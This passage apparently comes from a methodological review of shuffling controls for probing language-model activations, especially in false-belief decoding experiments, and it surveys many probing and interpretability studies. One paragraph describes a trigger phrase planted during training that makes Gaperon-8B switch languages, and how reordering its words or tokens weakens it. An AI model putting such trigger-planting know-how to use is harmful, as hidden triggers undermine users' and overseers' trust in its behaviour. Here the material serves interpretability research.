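The effect of shuffling also depended on the test. Training on shuffled text lowered scores by an average of 1.75 points on two tasks from SuperGLUE, a harder set of tests, and by 8.1 points on six tasks that depend more on context. One of these six was WinoGrande, where the model must work out which of two candidates a sentence refers to. Accuracy there fell from 62.9% to 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%.

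Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs*, found a much larger loss in one of the same models. Their probes predict which words in a sentence are directly linked by grammar, such as a verb and its object. The probes recovered 81.5% of these links from BERT, but at most 9.3% from the RoBERTa trained on permuted sentences. A random tree connecting n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or about 9% for a 22-word sentence, so 9.3% is about what guessing would achieve.

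An ordinary RoBERTa would have been a closer comparison than BERT, but four other ordinary models scored between 0.76 and 0.79, so the difference in architecture is unlikely to explain the gap. The type of probe might explain part of it, since Ravishankar and colleagues had used another type and found that links between adjacent words survived training on shuffled text fairly well.

Both studies are about what a model can learn without word order. They don't predict how a normally trained model will process a shuffled trial.

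### What to move

An experimenter can shuffle a trial's tokens, words, blocks of consecutive words or whole sentences. The table shows each option applied to one short trial. The trial has 12 words and 15 tokens, assuming a tokenizer that splits "necklace" into "neck" and "lace" and treats each full stop as a token.

| What moves | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Mia hides the necklace upstairs. Then she sleeps while Leo moves it. |
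| Sentences | Then she sleeps while Leo moves it. Mia hides the necklace upstairs. |
| Blocks of three words | she sleeps while Mia hides the Leo moves it. necklace upstairs. Then |
| Words within each block of three | the Mia hides Then upstairs. necklace while she sleeps moves it. Leo |
| Words within each sentence | the upstairs. Mia necklace hides while it. Leo she Then moves sleeps |
| All words | moves the Then it. Mia while upstairs. Leo hides she necklace sleeps |
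| All tokens | lace it while . Mia moves upstairs neck Then . the Leo sleeps hides she |

Even the mildest change can affect the condition. If the sentences are reversed, Leo moves something before Mia has hidden the necklace, so it is no longer clear that she has a false belief.

The next table lists what each kind of shuffle keeps.

| What moves | Word counts | Length in words | Length in tokens | Neighbouring pairs | Position | Sentence boundaries |
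|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | kept | kept | nearly kept | kept inside sentences | kept only within the sentence | kept |
| Blocks of three words | kept | kept | nearly kept | about two thirds kept | lost | mostly lost |
| Words within each block of three | kept | kept | nearly kept | about a quarter kept | kept to within two words | blurred |
| Words within each sentence | kept | kept | nearly kept | about one per sentence | kept only to the sentence | kept, but full stops move |
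| All words | kept | kept | nearly kept | about one per trial | lost | lost |
| All tokens | lost for words of several tokens | lost | kept | about one pair of tokens | lost | lost |

Shuffling the words can slightly change the number of tokens, because many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it. The first word of a text has no such space, so the tokenizer may split it differently than it would later in the text.

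The figure of one pair per trial follows from a short calculation. In a random order of n different words, the probability that a word still comes directly before its old neighbour is 1/n. A text has n − 1 such pairs, so the expected number that survive is

(n − 1) × 1/n = 1 − 1/n

A random shuffle leaves about one adjacent word pair intact on average, however long the text is. In a 29-word story, one surviving pair out of 28 hardly matters, but a five-word sentence has only four pairs and keeps 20% of them on average. Shuffling within sentences therefore preserves more pairs than shuffling the whole text. With ten sentences of eight words, it keeps almost nine of the 70 pairs within sentences on average, while shuffling all 80 words together keeps about one pair out of 79.

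Sinha and colleagues forced every word into a new position, but this can still leave most pairs of adjacent words intact. For example, if each word moves one place to the right and the last word moves to the front, only one pair is broken.

Short texts are also easier to put back in order. In *Language Re-generation* (2026), language models could recover much of the structure of scrambled sentences, but they did far worse on fully shuffled sentences when those were long.

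Shuffling a text in blocks disrupts it more or less depending on the block size. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, cut texts of 1,024 tokens into equal blocks and shuffled the blocks. They compared the shuffled texts with the originals using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short sequences two texts share. The score was 0.86 for blocks of 16 tokens, 0.42 for blocks of four and 0.03 for single tokens.

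How much a model loses also depends on the unit. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small language models on Wikipedia to predict text that followed 512 tokens of shuffled context. They measured the share of the context's benefit that shuffling removed:

(L_shuffled − L_intact) / (L_none − L_intact)

Here L is the average prediction error when the extra context is shuffled, intact or absent. For text 256 to 512 tokens after the shuffled part, shuffling all words removed 84% of the benefit of the extra context. Shuffling words within sentences removed 55%, shuffling blocks of three words 50%, and shuffling whole sentences 14%. These figures are for predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article, which seldom depends on who did what to whom. A belief condition often does, so it may be more sensitive to small changes in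 order.

### Two results that depend on the unit

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) studies rationales, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Wang and Wei had one model write a rationale for each question, shuffled it, and gave it to an answering model. They measured how often the answer was right and did not use a classifier on activations. The table gives the results for one of their eight combinations of models. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions, and MATH-Hard has open-ended math problems.

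| Rationale | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the words of the rationale shows that order matters, although the words alone still provided 57% of the rationale's benefit on MMLU-Pro and 41% on MATH-Hard. An experimenter who had shuffled only the sentences would have concluded that order hardly matters.

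To express how much order a block restores, Wang and Wei use

GR(n) = (accuracy with blocks of n words − accuracy with shuffled words) / (accuracy with shuffled sentences − accuracy with shuffled words)

For blocks of three words on MMLU-Pro, this is (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 0.63. Most of what shuffling the words destroyed was therefore in very short phrases. Removing the sentences that stated the answer made little or no difference, whether the rationales were intact or had their sentences shuffled, which suggests that the rationales did not help simply by containing the answer. Wikipedia passages on the same topic brought almost no gain.

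The difference between shuffling words and shuffling tokens can be even greater. During training, the developers of the language model Gaperon-8B planted a harmless trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested the three words in every order. The original order worked 98.9% of the time and four others more than 96%. Only the complete reversal was clearly weaker, at 69.8%. When they scrambled the nine tokens across word boundaries, the attention heads that normally pick up the trigger had almost no effect.

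Kulumba and colleagues suggest that early layers assemble each word from its tokens, which requires the right order, and then combine the three words largely regardless of order. Shuffling tokens therefore breaks up words as well as rearranging them. A control meant to preserve lexical cues has to shuffle whole words. Otherwise, accuracy may fall only because the tokens of the word that reveals the condition were separated.

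Researchers can also use several kinds of shuffle in the same study. Jia (2026), in *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension*, used activations to predict brain recordings. The controls included shuffled tokens and shuffled blocks within a story, and Jia compared each result with the control that came closest to it. Of 432 summary results, 67 met the criterion for exceeding the controls.

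### Which part to shuffle

An input often contains other text besides a story, such as instructions, a question or chat-format markers. Researchers usually shuffle only the part whose effect they want to measure. In *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much earlier text helps a model predict a 30-token passage, and shuffled only the earlier text.

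The effect of shuffling can depend on which part of the input is shuffled. When Wang and Wei shuffled the questions instead of the rationales, the answering model needed much longer intact blocks before its accuracy recovered.

A shuffle can also be limited to part of the input. In another analysis, Barenholtz shuffled only the tokens within a certain range of distances from the passage and left the closer tokens in order. Doing the same with the stories about Ned would shuffle only the part that differs between the two conditions, so the scene with the photograph would still make sense.

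### Capitals and punctuation

Many programs split a text at its spaces, so each word keeps its capital letters and any comma or full stop attached to it. The word "group." keeps its full stop wherever it lands in O'Connor and Andreas's examples, as do "tree." and "ground." in the shuffled story about Ned. A reader or a model can still use the full stops to identify which words ended a sentence.

Removing capitals and punctuation would hide these traces, but the experimenters would have to remove them from the intact stories too, or the two versions would differ in more than word order. Another option is to shuffle punctuation marks as separate units. This keeps the number of each mark the same, so if only one condition contains a question mark, it would still distinguish the conditions after shuffling.

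### How many random orders

One random order may happen to keep an important phrase together, and another may break it up. Barenholtz's main analysis used a single random order for each text and context length to estimate how quickly the benefit of intact word order fades with distance. A single order was good enough for the average across collections of texts but not for each collection. Repeating the analysis with 20 orders on a smaller sample left the average exponent at 1.04, but the exponent for French talks fell from 1.43 to 1.16, and the fit of the curve (r²) for Finnish literature improved from 0.55 to 0.97.

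For decoding accuracy, the effect of using R orders per trial is roughly

variance = V_trials + V_orders / R

V_trials is the variance from having a limited number of trials, and V_orders is the variance from the choice of order. Using more orders reduces only V_orders. With twenty shuffled versions of each false-belief story, there would still be 38 independent pairs.

All versions of a story must also stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, their shared vocabulary and label can inflate accuracy.

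If a program restarts its random number generator with the same seed for every trial, it rearranges all trials of the same length in the same way. A word's new position would then still reveal its old one. For example, the fifth word might always move to second place. Using the same rearrangement for both stories in a pair is useful, because the shuffled stories then differ only at the words where the originals differ, but each new pair should get a new rearrangement.

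### Where to read the activations

Many experimenters read the last token because, as Kulumba and colleagues point out, it is the only position with access to the entire input. But shuffling changes which word is in that position. If every intact trial ends in "it", the shuffled trials may end in "sleeps", "Leo" or "the". This variation adds noise to what the probe reads, and it can add a new cue if a word that reveals the condition happens to come last. Leaving the end of the input unshuffled avoids the problem, as with the question after each story in the false-belief experiment.

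Averaging over all tokens has a different consequence. At layer 0 the probe receives

(e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n

where e_i is the embedding of the i-th token. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so as long as the tokens stay the same, no shuffle can change this average or the accuracy of a probe that uses it. The 87% that Abdelwahab and colleagues reached for ambition at layer 0 would remain 87%. Experimenters can use this to check their own code. If accuracy at layer 0 changes noticeably, either the shuffle has altered the tokens or the program contains a mistake.

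### A new probe or the old one

After shuffling, the experimenters can answer different questions by testing the original probe on the shuffled trials, training a new probe on them, or testing that new probe on intact trials.

| Trained on | Tested on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Intact trials | Intact trials | Can a probe decode the condition from ordinary text? |
| Shuffled trials | Shuffled trials | Do the activations for shuffled text still reveal the condition? |
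| Intact trials | Shuffled trials | Does the pattern that the original probe learned survive shuffling? |
| Shuffled trials | Intact trials | Does a pattern learned from shuffled text also work on ordinary text? |

The original probe can fail on shuffled text even when the activations still contain the information. Suppose its sums w · h + b are about +2 for false-belief stories and −2 for true-belief stories, with the cut-off at 0. Because shuffled text is unusual, it may shift all the activations in the same direction. If the sums drop by 3, they become about −1 and −5. The probe then labels every story as true belief, so its accuracy is 50%. Its AUROC is still 1, because every false-belief story still has a higher sum than every true-belief story. A new probe would have a different b and classify every story correctly. Experimenters who reuse a probe should therefore report AUROC as well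 as accuracy.

A new probe has the opposite weakness, because it may find a cue that the original one never used. If it scores well on shuffled trials, the vocabulary is enough to decode the condition, but the original probe may still have relied on something else.

O'Connor and Andreas dealt with unfamiliar input by training a new language model for each kind of shuffle. Khandelwal and colleagues had earlier shuffled the context only when testing a trained model. Some changes that had large effects in that kind of test removed almost no usable information once a model had trained on them. Training a new probe on shuffled trials adapts only the probe. The language model has still learned from ordinary text, and it may process a shuffled story poorly just because similar text was rare in its training data.

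## What a fall in accuracy shows

Decoding accuracy in the false-belief experiment averaged 75% for the large models on intact stories, and 55% across all models on shuffled ones. Jamali and colleagues write that shuffling "kept the same words in the statement but eliminated the contextual information". They take the drop as evidence that the activations consistently encode features of theory of mind. They don't spell out the steps in between, but the argument seems to run like this:

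1. A shuffled story contains the same words in the same numbers as the original.
2. A probe that relied only on which words occur would therefore do as well on shuffled stories as on intact ones.
3. Shuffling the stories lowers accuracy.
4. So the probe relied on something that word order carries.
5. That something is the meaning of the condition, here whether a character's belief is true or false.

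Shuffling whole words keeps the words the same, and the drop is credible even with only 38 pairs of stories. If step 2 also holds, step 4 follows, but it rules out only a probe that relied entirely on which words occur. Much of a probe's accuracy could still come from vocabulary. Suppose a telltale word identified the condition in 30% of the stories and the probe guessed on the rest. Vocabulary alone would then produce an accuracy of 30% + 35% = 65%. If shuffling lowered accuracy from 75% to 65%, words would still account for 15 of the original 25 points above chance.

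The doubtful steps are 2, which assumes that the probe can still detect a keyword after shuffling, and 5, which assumes that word order conveys only the meaning of the condition.

### Can a probe still detect a keyword in shuffled text?

Step 2 is exactly true for a bag-of-words classifier, because shuffling leaves its input unchanged. But the probe's input in the false-belief experiment was only the activations at the question, so a word such as "unaware" could affect the probe only by influencing those activations through attention. If shuffling weakens that influence, a probe that relied only on "unaware" will also do worse.

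How much weakening would it take? Assume that the probe's sum w · h + b follows a normal distribution in each condition, with the same spread in both. Let d be the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. With the cut-off halfway between them,

accuracy = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to d = 1.35 and 55% to d = 0.25. If shuffling reduced the effect of the keywords on the question tokens to about a fifth of its normal strength and left the noise unchanged, a pure keyword probe would produce the whole drop.

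Such a reduction is plausible because of how question tokens obtain information from a story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues traced this process in Llama-3-70B in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025). In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model marks every character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. It stores the marks for a character, their container and its drink together at the word for the drink. When a question mentions a character and a container, their marks also reach the last token. Attention then matches them to the stored set and retrieves the drink.

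To test this account, Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the last token from one story into another. At layers 34 to 52, this switched the answer to the other drink in the receiving story, so these layers must hold a reference to a place in the story. After layer 56, the copied activations carried over the drink from the first story. When a story states that Bob can observe Carla, the model also adds a mark linking the two characters, which it uses to look up what Carla did.

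In a shuffled story, no sentence describes Ned as "unaware". The model may therefore store no link between the two words, so it may not retrieve anything about unawareness when asked about Ned. This is a prediction from the account by Prakash and colleagues, who did not test shuffled stories.

Unusual text can also lower decoding accuracy while its meaning stays intact. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, decoded whether factual statements were true from the activations of ten models. They then rewrote the statements with typos, stray punctuation or the word order of Yoda, the Star Wars character ("Much to learn, you still have"), or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on each version, so a mismatch between training and test text cannot explain the results. To measure how unusual a text of N tokens is, they used its perplexity,

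perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens))

which is high when the model finds the tokens hard to predict. For simple statements in Llama 3.1 8B, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original wording. With typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order, AUROC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity.

The Yoda version is the closest to shuffling because it changes the word order, although the statement stays intelligible. Part of the fall in accuracy on shuffled stories may likewise come from their strangeness, and the size of that part probably depends on the model. For the same simple statements, the slope relating AUROC to perplexity was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B but only −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B. Perplexity also doesn't explain every fall, since translation lowered AUROC without making the text harder to predict. Haller and colleagues decoded whether a statement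 was true, not whether a keyword was present, so their results make step 2 less certain but don't show that it fails.

Even when accuracy falls, the model's activations for a shuffled story still contain enough information to recover the keyword. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different texts lead to different sequences of activations, and gives an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from them. But a linear probe that receives one average over the question tokens has far less information than that algorithm.

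### Checking whether the keyword reaches the probe

Experimenters can defend step 2 by training a second probe to detect the keyword at the read-out tokens of shuffled texts. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) describes linear probes that use the activations at one token in Llama-2-7b to predict that token or a nearby one. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes were unusually bad at predicting both that token and the ones before it. A word can therefore be hard to decode even one position later, so experimenters shouldn't assume that a keyword is still decodable at the end of a story.

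When a keyword marks the condition perfectly, as "sleeps" did in the sentences about Mia and Leo, detecting the keyword is the same task as decoding the condition. If a new probe trained on the shuffled sentences identifies the condition 55% of the time, it also detects the keyword 55% of the time. Step 2 has then failed for that keyword, and we can't tell from the fall in accuracy whether the original probe relied on it.

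The check is more useful if the experimenters tested the original probe on the shuffled trials without retraining it. If that probe scores 55% while a new one detects "sleeps" in the same activations 95% of the time, information about the word evidently reaches the read-out tokens, but the original probe does not respond to it, at least in the form it takes there. The check also works when each keyword occurs in only some of the trials, as when one false-belief story says "unaware" and another says "wasn't looking". Experimenters could write a few hundred extra texts, put "unaware" in half of them, and compare how well a probe detects the word before and after shuffling.

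The keyword may still have an effect even if the second probe fails. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify each token from its own activations. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, lowest around the middle of the model, and somewhat higher again in later layers. They also compared sentences in groups of three: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A model passed if the activations for the original and the paraphrase were more similar to each other than either was to those for the distractor. Failures were most common in roughly the same middle layers where tokens were hardest to identify. Shared words therefore still affected the activations in those layers, although a linear probe could no longer easily identify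 the words.

A better test is to put the keyword into coherent text that lacks the condition:

"Ned watches the wind blow the apple to the ground, unaware that he has left his keys at home."

Ned's belief about the apple is true, so a probe that relies on "unaware" will get this story wrong. The sentence is ordinary English and connects "unaware" to Ned, so neither reason why information about a keyword might not reach the question tokens applies. Experimenters would need many such stories, along with false-belief stories that contain none of the usual keywords. If the original probe classified both kinds correctly, the keyword explanation would fail regardless of the probe's accuracy on the shuffled stories.

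Single words influence how models respond to false-belief stories. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* uses passages that end either with what John thinks ("John thinks the book is in the") or with where he looks for it. Both the 41 models and the human participants were more likely to attribute a false belief to John after "thinks", although the events were the same. Each kind of ending appeared equally often with true and false beliefs, so the ending did not indicate the condition. In a less balanced set of stories, a probe could learn to rely on the verb.

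### Phrases, templates and situations

Even if step 2 passes these checks and the probe did rely on word order, it may have used only fixed phrases, sentence patterns or the layout of the text, which shuffling also disrupts. In the false-belief story about the jewelry box, for example, Mary's son "wasn't looking". Shuffling splits this phrase, putting "wasn't" just before "opens" and "looking" just after "Mary". A probe that had learned the phrase would fail on the shuffled version even if it had never represented anyone's belief.

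When the 17-word story about Ned is shuffled, any given pair of adjacent words has only a 6% chance of staying together in the same order. Some pairs still do by luck, and the printed shuffled version contains both "Ned leaves" and "is unaware".

To see what a fall can distinguish, imagine a set of 30-word stories that differ only in one sentence:

- False belief: "Mia wasn't looking when Leo moved the ball."
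- True belief: "Leo moved the ball when Mia was watching."

Four hypothetical probes classify these stories perfectly, each using a different cue. The keyword probe answers "false belief" if "wasn't" occurs anywhere in the story. The phrase probe gives that answer only if "looking" comes directly after "wasn't". The template probe gives it if the part about looking comes before the part about moving, and the situation probe gives it if Mia didn't see the move.

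The experimenters then alter the stories in four ways and test the same probes again. They shuffle all the words, or only the words within each block of three. They also paraphrase the stories, writing "Leo moved the ball behind Mia's back" for false belief and "Mia saw Leo move the ball" for true belief. In the fourth test, they swap the two names. After the swap, Mia moves the ball herself, so her belief about its location is true in both "Leo wasn't looking when Mia moved the ball" and "Mia moved the ball when Leo was watching". The table shows the accuracy to expect if each cue still reaches the read-out tokens.

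| Probe | All words shuffled | Words shuffled within blocks of three | Paraphrase | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Phrase | 52% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Template | 50% | nearly 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Situation | about 50% | between 50% and 100% | 100% | 100% |

The phrase probe's accuracy depends on how often shuffling leaves "wasn't looking" intact. The probe gets every true-belief story right because those stories never contain "wasn't". It gets a false-belief story right only if the phrase is intact, which happens in 3% of cases when all the words are shuffled and 26% when they are shuffled within blocks. Its average accuracy across true-belief and false-belief stories is therefore 52% with the full shuffle and 63% with the block shuffle. The template probe scores 0% on the paraphrases because they happen to reverse the order of looking and moving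 in both conditions. It could score anywhere up to 100% on other paraphrases, so experimenters should vary the sentence structure as well as the words.

The situation probe's score on shuffled stories is the hardest to predict because it depends on how well the model can reconstruct what happened. Some models recover a good deal of meaning from shuffled text.

Shuffling all the words helps distinguish the keyword probe from the phrase, template and situation probes, but hardly distinguishes those three from one another. Suppose someone considers all four equally likely before the experiment. They expect a large fall in accuracy with a probability of 95% for each of the phrase, template and situation probes, and 30% for the keyword probe, because the keyword may not reach the read-out tokens. If accuracy does fall sharply, the probability of the keyword probe drops from 25% to about 10%, but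 the probability of the situation probe rises only from 25% to 30%. The fall is therefore decent evidence for step 4 but very weak evidence for step 5.

Shuffling in blocks helps to distinguish the phrase probe from the template probe. If the experimenters move whole blocks of three words and keep the order inside each block, the phrase probe scores about 85% and the template probe about 50%. The scores are roughly reversed if they move words within blocks instead. Only the paraphrase and the swapped names distinguish the situation probe from the others. A real probe may combine several cues in its weighted sum, in which case each change would lower its accuracy part of the way.

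### Which meaning does the probe decode?

Even a probe that responds to the situation may not be decoding belief. When Mia misses the move, her belief is false, but her information is also out of date, and the story mentions two locations for the ball. In many stories, the right answer is also the location that the text mentions first. Shuffling the words obscures all of these features, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one the probe was using.

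Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) separated some of these possibilities in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*. They took the belief stories, photograph stories and Python programs described earlier and arranged them in closely matched pairs. They worked mainly with Qwen2.5-14B and partly with Gemma-2-27B.

In one story, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives away, and the truck then moves to Juniper Lane without her knowing. The model should answer Elm Avenue when asked where she would go to find it. The matched story swaps the two streets and lets Alice see the move, so the answer is still Elm Avenue but her belief is up to date. Other pairs change the answer but not whether the belief is up to date, and a third set changes both. The photographs and programs are paired in the same way. In the programs, later changes to the list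 `a` also change `b` after `b = a`, but not after `b = a.copy()`.

Sahin and colleagues then copied each attention head's output at the last token from one text of a pair to the other. They scored each head by how far this moved the model's answer, a method called causal mediation:

score = M(with the copied output) − M(without it)

A logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. M is the logit of the answer the copy should produce minus the logit of the correct answer. In the example, copying from the story in which Alice misses the move should shift the other story's answer from Elm Avenue towards Juniper Lane, where the truck first stood. A head that only carried the words "Elm Avenue" would not cause this shift.

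Of the 1,920 heads in Qwen, 49 had a significant effect on the belief pairs whose answer stayed the same, and the most prominent were in layers 29 to 35. The heads that mattered when only the answer changed were mostly in layers 36 to 46, and the two patterns of scores had a correlation of 0.21. For pairs that changed both, the sum of the two patterns predicted the scores with a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.81 and 0.72 for the individual patterns. Gemma showed the same additive relationship. The model thus seems to detect that a record is out of date in one step and retrieve the answer in another. Largely the same heads mattered for the photographs and for the programs, which involve no people.

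In the stories, however, the answer to a question about an outdated belief was always the first location in the text, so a head that merely pointed to the first location would have looked like one that detects false beliefs.

Sahin and colleagues separated the two with 144 Python programs that varied the position of the relevant list element independently of whether the list was a copy. For every pair of programs, they computed how different the heads' outputs were, then compared these differences with an idealised pattern in which two programs differ only if one uses a copy and the other does not. For the heads they had selected with the belief stories, the rank correlation with this pattern was 0.78. The correlation was at most 0.30 for patterns based on three measures of position, and 0.15 for one based on the answer. Heads chosen for their effect on beliefs about food trucks and hair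 colour also distinguished copied lists from shared ones.

Position mattered more in a second set of programs, which expressed the copying in three different ways. The choice of expression made almost no difference, but the same heads correlated at 0.50 with position and only 0.23 with whether the list was a copy. So the researchers ran another causal test on pairs of programs with the answer in exactly the same position. Copying the outputs of these heads still shifted the model's answers, about as much as in unmatched pairs. The effect therefore does not require a difference in position, though the heads may also carry information about position.

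Another of their experiments gives weaker support. They took the average difference between the activations for false and true beliefs after layer 41, multiplied it by four, and added it to the activations for true-belief stories. Accuracy fell from 92.9% to 64.4%. But a vector of the same length, computed after shuffling the condition labels, lowered it to 78.2%, so about half of the loss was not specific to belief. Subtracting the original vector from the activations for false-belief stories barely changed accuracy, although it shifted attention towards the object's current location.

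The study included no shuffled stories, so we can't tell from it what the 2023 probes decoded. But a general signal for outdated information could produce the same results, including the fall after shuffling. Experimenters would have to show that their probe responds to something more specific than outdated information before concluding from such a fall that a model represents beliefs.

Sahin and colleagues point out that computation specific to beliefs may exist alongside the shared mechanism. They found no heads that responded only to beliefs, but that does not prove there are none. Their interventions changed only the last token, so they could have missed earlier computation, such as inferring from Alice's route that she cannot see the truck. The photographs and programs require no such inference. Sahin and colleagues also concede that the model might be following very abstract templates,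 because all the stories have a simple, regular structure.

The shared mechanism may not be limited to outdated information. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, gave three small models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." Other texts put the second colour into a belief, a dream, a film, the past or a hypothetical situation. They searched the activations for a small group of directions that controlled which colour the model named. Directions found with one kind of text also worked for the others, at 71% to 89% of full strength depending on the model, and beliefs did not stand out from the rest. In all these texts, one object has two colours, each valid in its own context, and neither has to be out of date. A false-belief story also fits this description, because the object has one location in reality and another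 in the character's mind.

What a probe decodes can also depend on where it reads the activations. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, the same researchers used texts that give one colour as a character's belief and another as the truth. A linear probe on the activations at a colour word could tell which of the two it was with 100% accuracy in layers 1 to 28. But the directions that controlled the colour at that position affected answers about the belief and answers about reality almost equally. The model was not yet choosing between belief and reality there. It did so at the end of the question, where removing the directions for belief reduced the share of correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero in OLMo-2-7B.

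## When decoding survives shuffling

Suppose a probe scores 75% on intact stories and 74% on shuffled ones. This result has two possible explanations. The more obvious one, the lexical explanation, is that the probe relied on lexical cues in both versions. If "unaware" occurs only in false-belief stories, for example, the probe can use that word to identify them in any word order. The recovery explanation is that the model worked out from the jumbled words what probably happened, so the probe could be decoding the situation in both versions.

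Under either explanation, the words themselves must give the condition away. Let B be the list of words in a trial with their counts, and X′ the shuffled trial. If every order is equally likely in both conditions, the order adds nothing to what the words reveal about the condition C:

I(C; X′) = I(C; B)

No model can recover information that existed only in the word order. For example, "Mia wakes before Leo moves the ball" and "Leo moves the ball before Mia wakes" become indistinguishable once shuffled. The lexical explanation is that single words are enough to reveal the condition, while the recovery explanation is that the model has to combine the words using world knowledge. A bag-of-words classifier can measure how well single words predict the condition.

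### Chef, chopped, onion

Most people who see the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion" in any order will assume that the chef did the chopping. The combination of words makes that event much more likely than the reverse. The word "chef" alone isn't enough to show who acted, since "chef", "fired" and "owner" suggest that someone fired the chef.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, explain why models can seem insensitive to word order: the order usually only confirms what the words already suggest. Given the words "chef", "chopped" and "onion", a reader can guess that the chef did the chopping. *Grammatical cues to subjecthood are redundant in a majority of simple clauses* (2022) reports the same redundancy across languages. Speakers need word order mainly for unexpected messages, such as "The onion chopped the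 chef".

This redundancy can be measured in bits. If the words alone make it 99% certain that the chef did the chopping, their order adds only 0.08 bits of information about who did it. In "The president advised the doctor", either person could plausibly have advised the other, so the order adds almost a full bit.

Papadimitriou and colleagues trained probes on the activations of nouns in BERT and GPT-2 to predict whether each noun was the subject or the object of its verb. They called a noun typical if its context-free embedding was enough to predict its role. They then shuffled the sentences, moving no word more than two places, and trained new probes. Accuracy stayed high at every layer for typical nouns but was close to chance for atypical ones. Since most nouns are typical, average accuracy would have suggested that the probes did not need word order. On intact sentences, probes on the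 later layers classified the nouns correctly, even when the researchers had swapped subject and object.

### Insensitivity to word order, 2021 and after

*Word Form Matters* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2025) summarises several 2021 studies which reported that shuffling words had little effect on the models of the time. Pham and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues found that models based on BERT remained accurate on language-understanding tasks when the input words were out of order. (Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa on shuffled text in a separate study.) Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar found that BERT was poor at recognising unnatural input and often made confident predictions about badly disordered text.

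Later work showed that such results, which seemed to favour the lexical explanation, depend heavily on the task. In *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) measured how redundant word order is, using the mutual information between sentences and their scrambled versions. This is high when the scrambled words nearly determine the original sentence. The more redundant the order was, the more often a model made the same prediction for both versions. On SST-2, where the model judges whether a film review is positive, predictions almost always stayed the same. On RTE, where it judges whether one text follows from another, agreement fell to near chance when the order was informative.

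Recent reasoning models can also use shuffled text. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models write out their reasoning on a problem. They then shuffled all the words in each model's reasoning and gave it back to the same model with the problem. The model had to answer without further reasoning. The table shows accuracy with intact and with shuffled reasoning.

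| Model | Competition mathematics | Graduate-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.0% → 77.7% | 58.1% → 48.0% | 55.9% → 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.3% → 62.2% | 71.2% → 55.6% | 50.3% → 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.7% → 89.7% | 78.8% → 69.7% | 63.5% → 27.2% |

With no reasoning, accuracy on the mathematics problems was between 0% and 4%, so the shuffled words clearly helped. However, they still included the answer. When Chen, Liao and colleagues masked the answer in GPT-OSS's intact reasoning, accuracy fell from 91.3% to 73.3%.

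When the researchers inserted the sentence "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer occurred, GPT-OSS still scored 64.9% with shuffled words, so it was not simply picking the most frequent number either. No fixed keyword can explain these scores, because every problem has its own answer. But the model may have recognised which number in the text fitted the problem without reconstructing the reasoning. Shuffling lowered scores much more in programming, where the order of the symbols is part of the answer.

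### Similarity between models

All these studies measured the models' answers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, October 2026) compared activations instead. It tested whether two models arrange the same sentences in similar ways in their activations, and how that similarity changes when one of the models receives altered sentences.

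Two models can't be compared activation by activation, because they have different numbers of activations and no common order for them. Wu and Khosla therefore used representational similarity analysis, which compares distances. For each sentence, they averaged the activations over all tokens at the next-to-last layer, which gave one list of numbers, h. The distance between sentences i and j in one model is

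D_ij = 1 − r(h_i, h_j)

where r is the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The similarity between models A and B is then the rank correlation between A's distances and B's distances over all pairs of sentences. It is 1 if both models rank the pairs from closest to most distant in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated.

A small invented example has three sentences: "The dog slept", "The cat dozed" and "The bank raised its rates".

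| Pair | Model A, intact | Model B, intact | Model B, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Dog and bank | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Cat and bank | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

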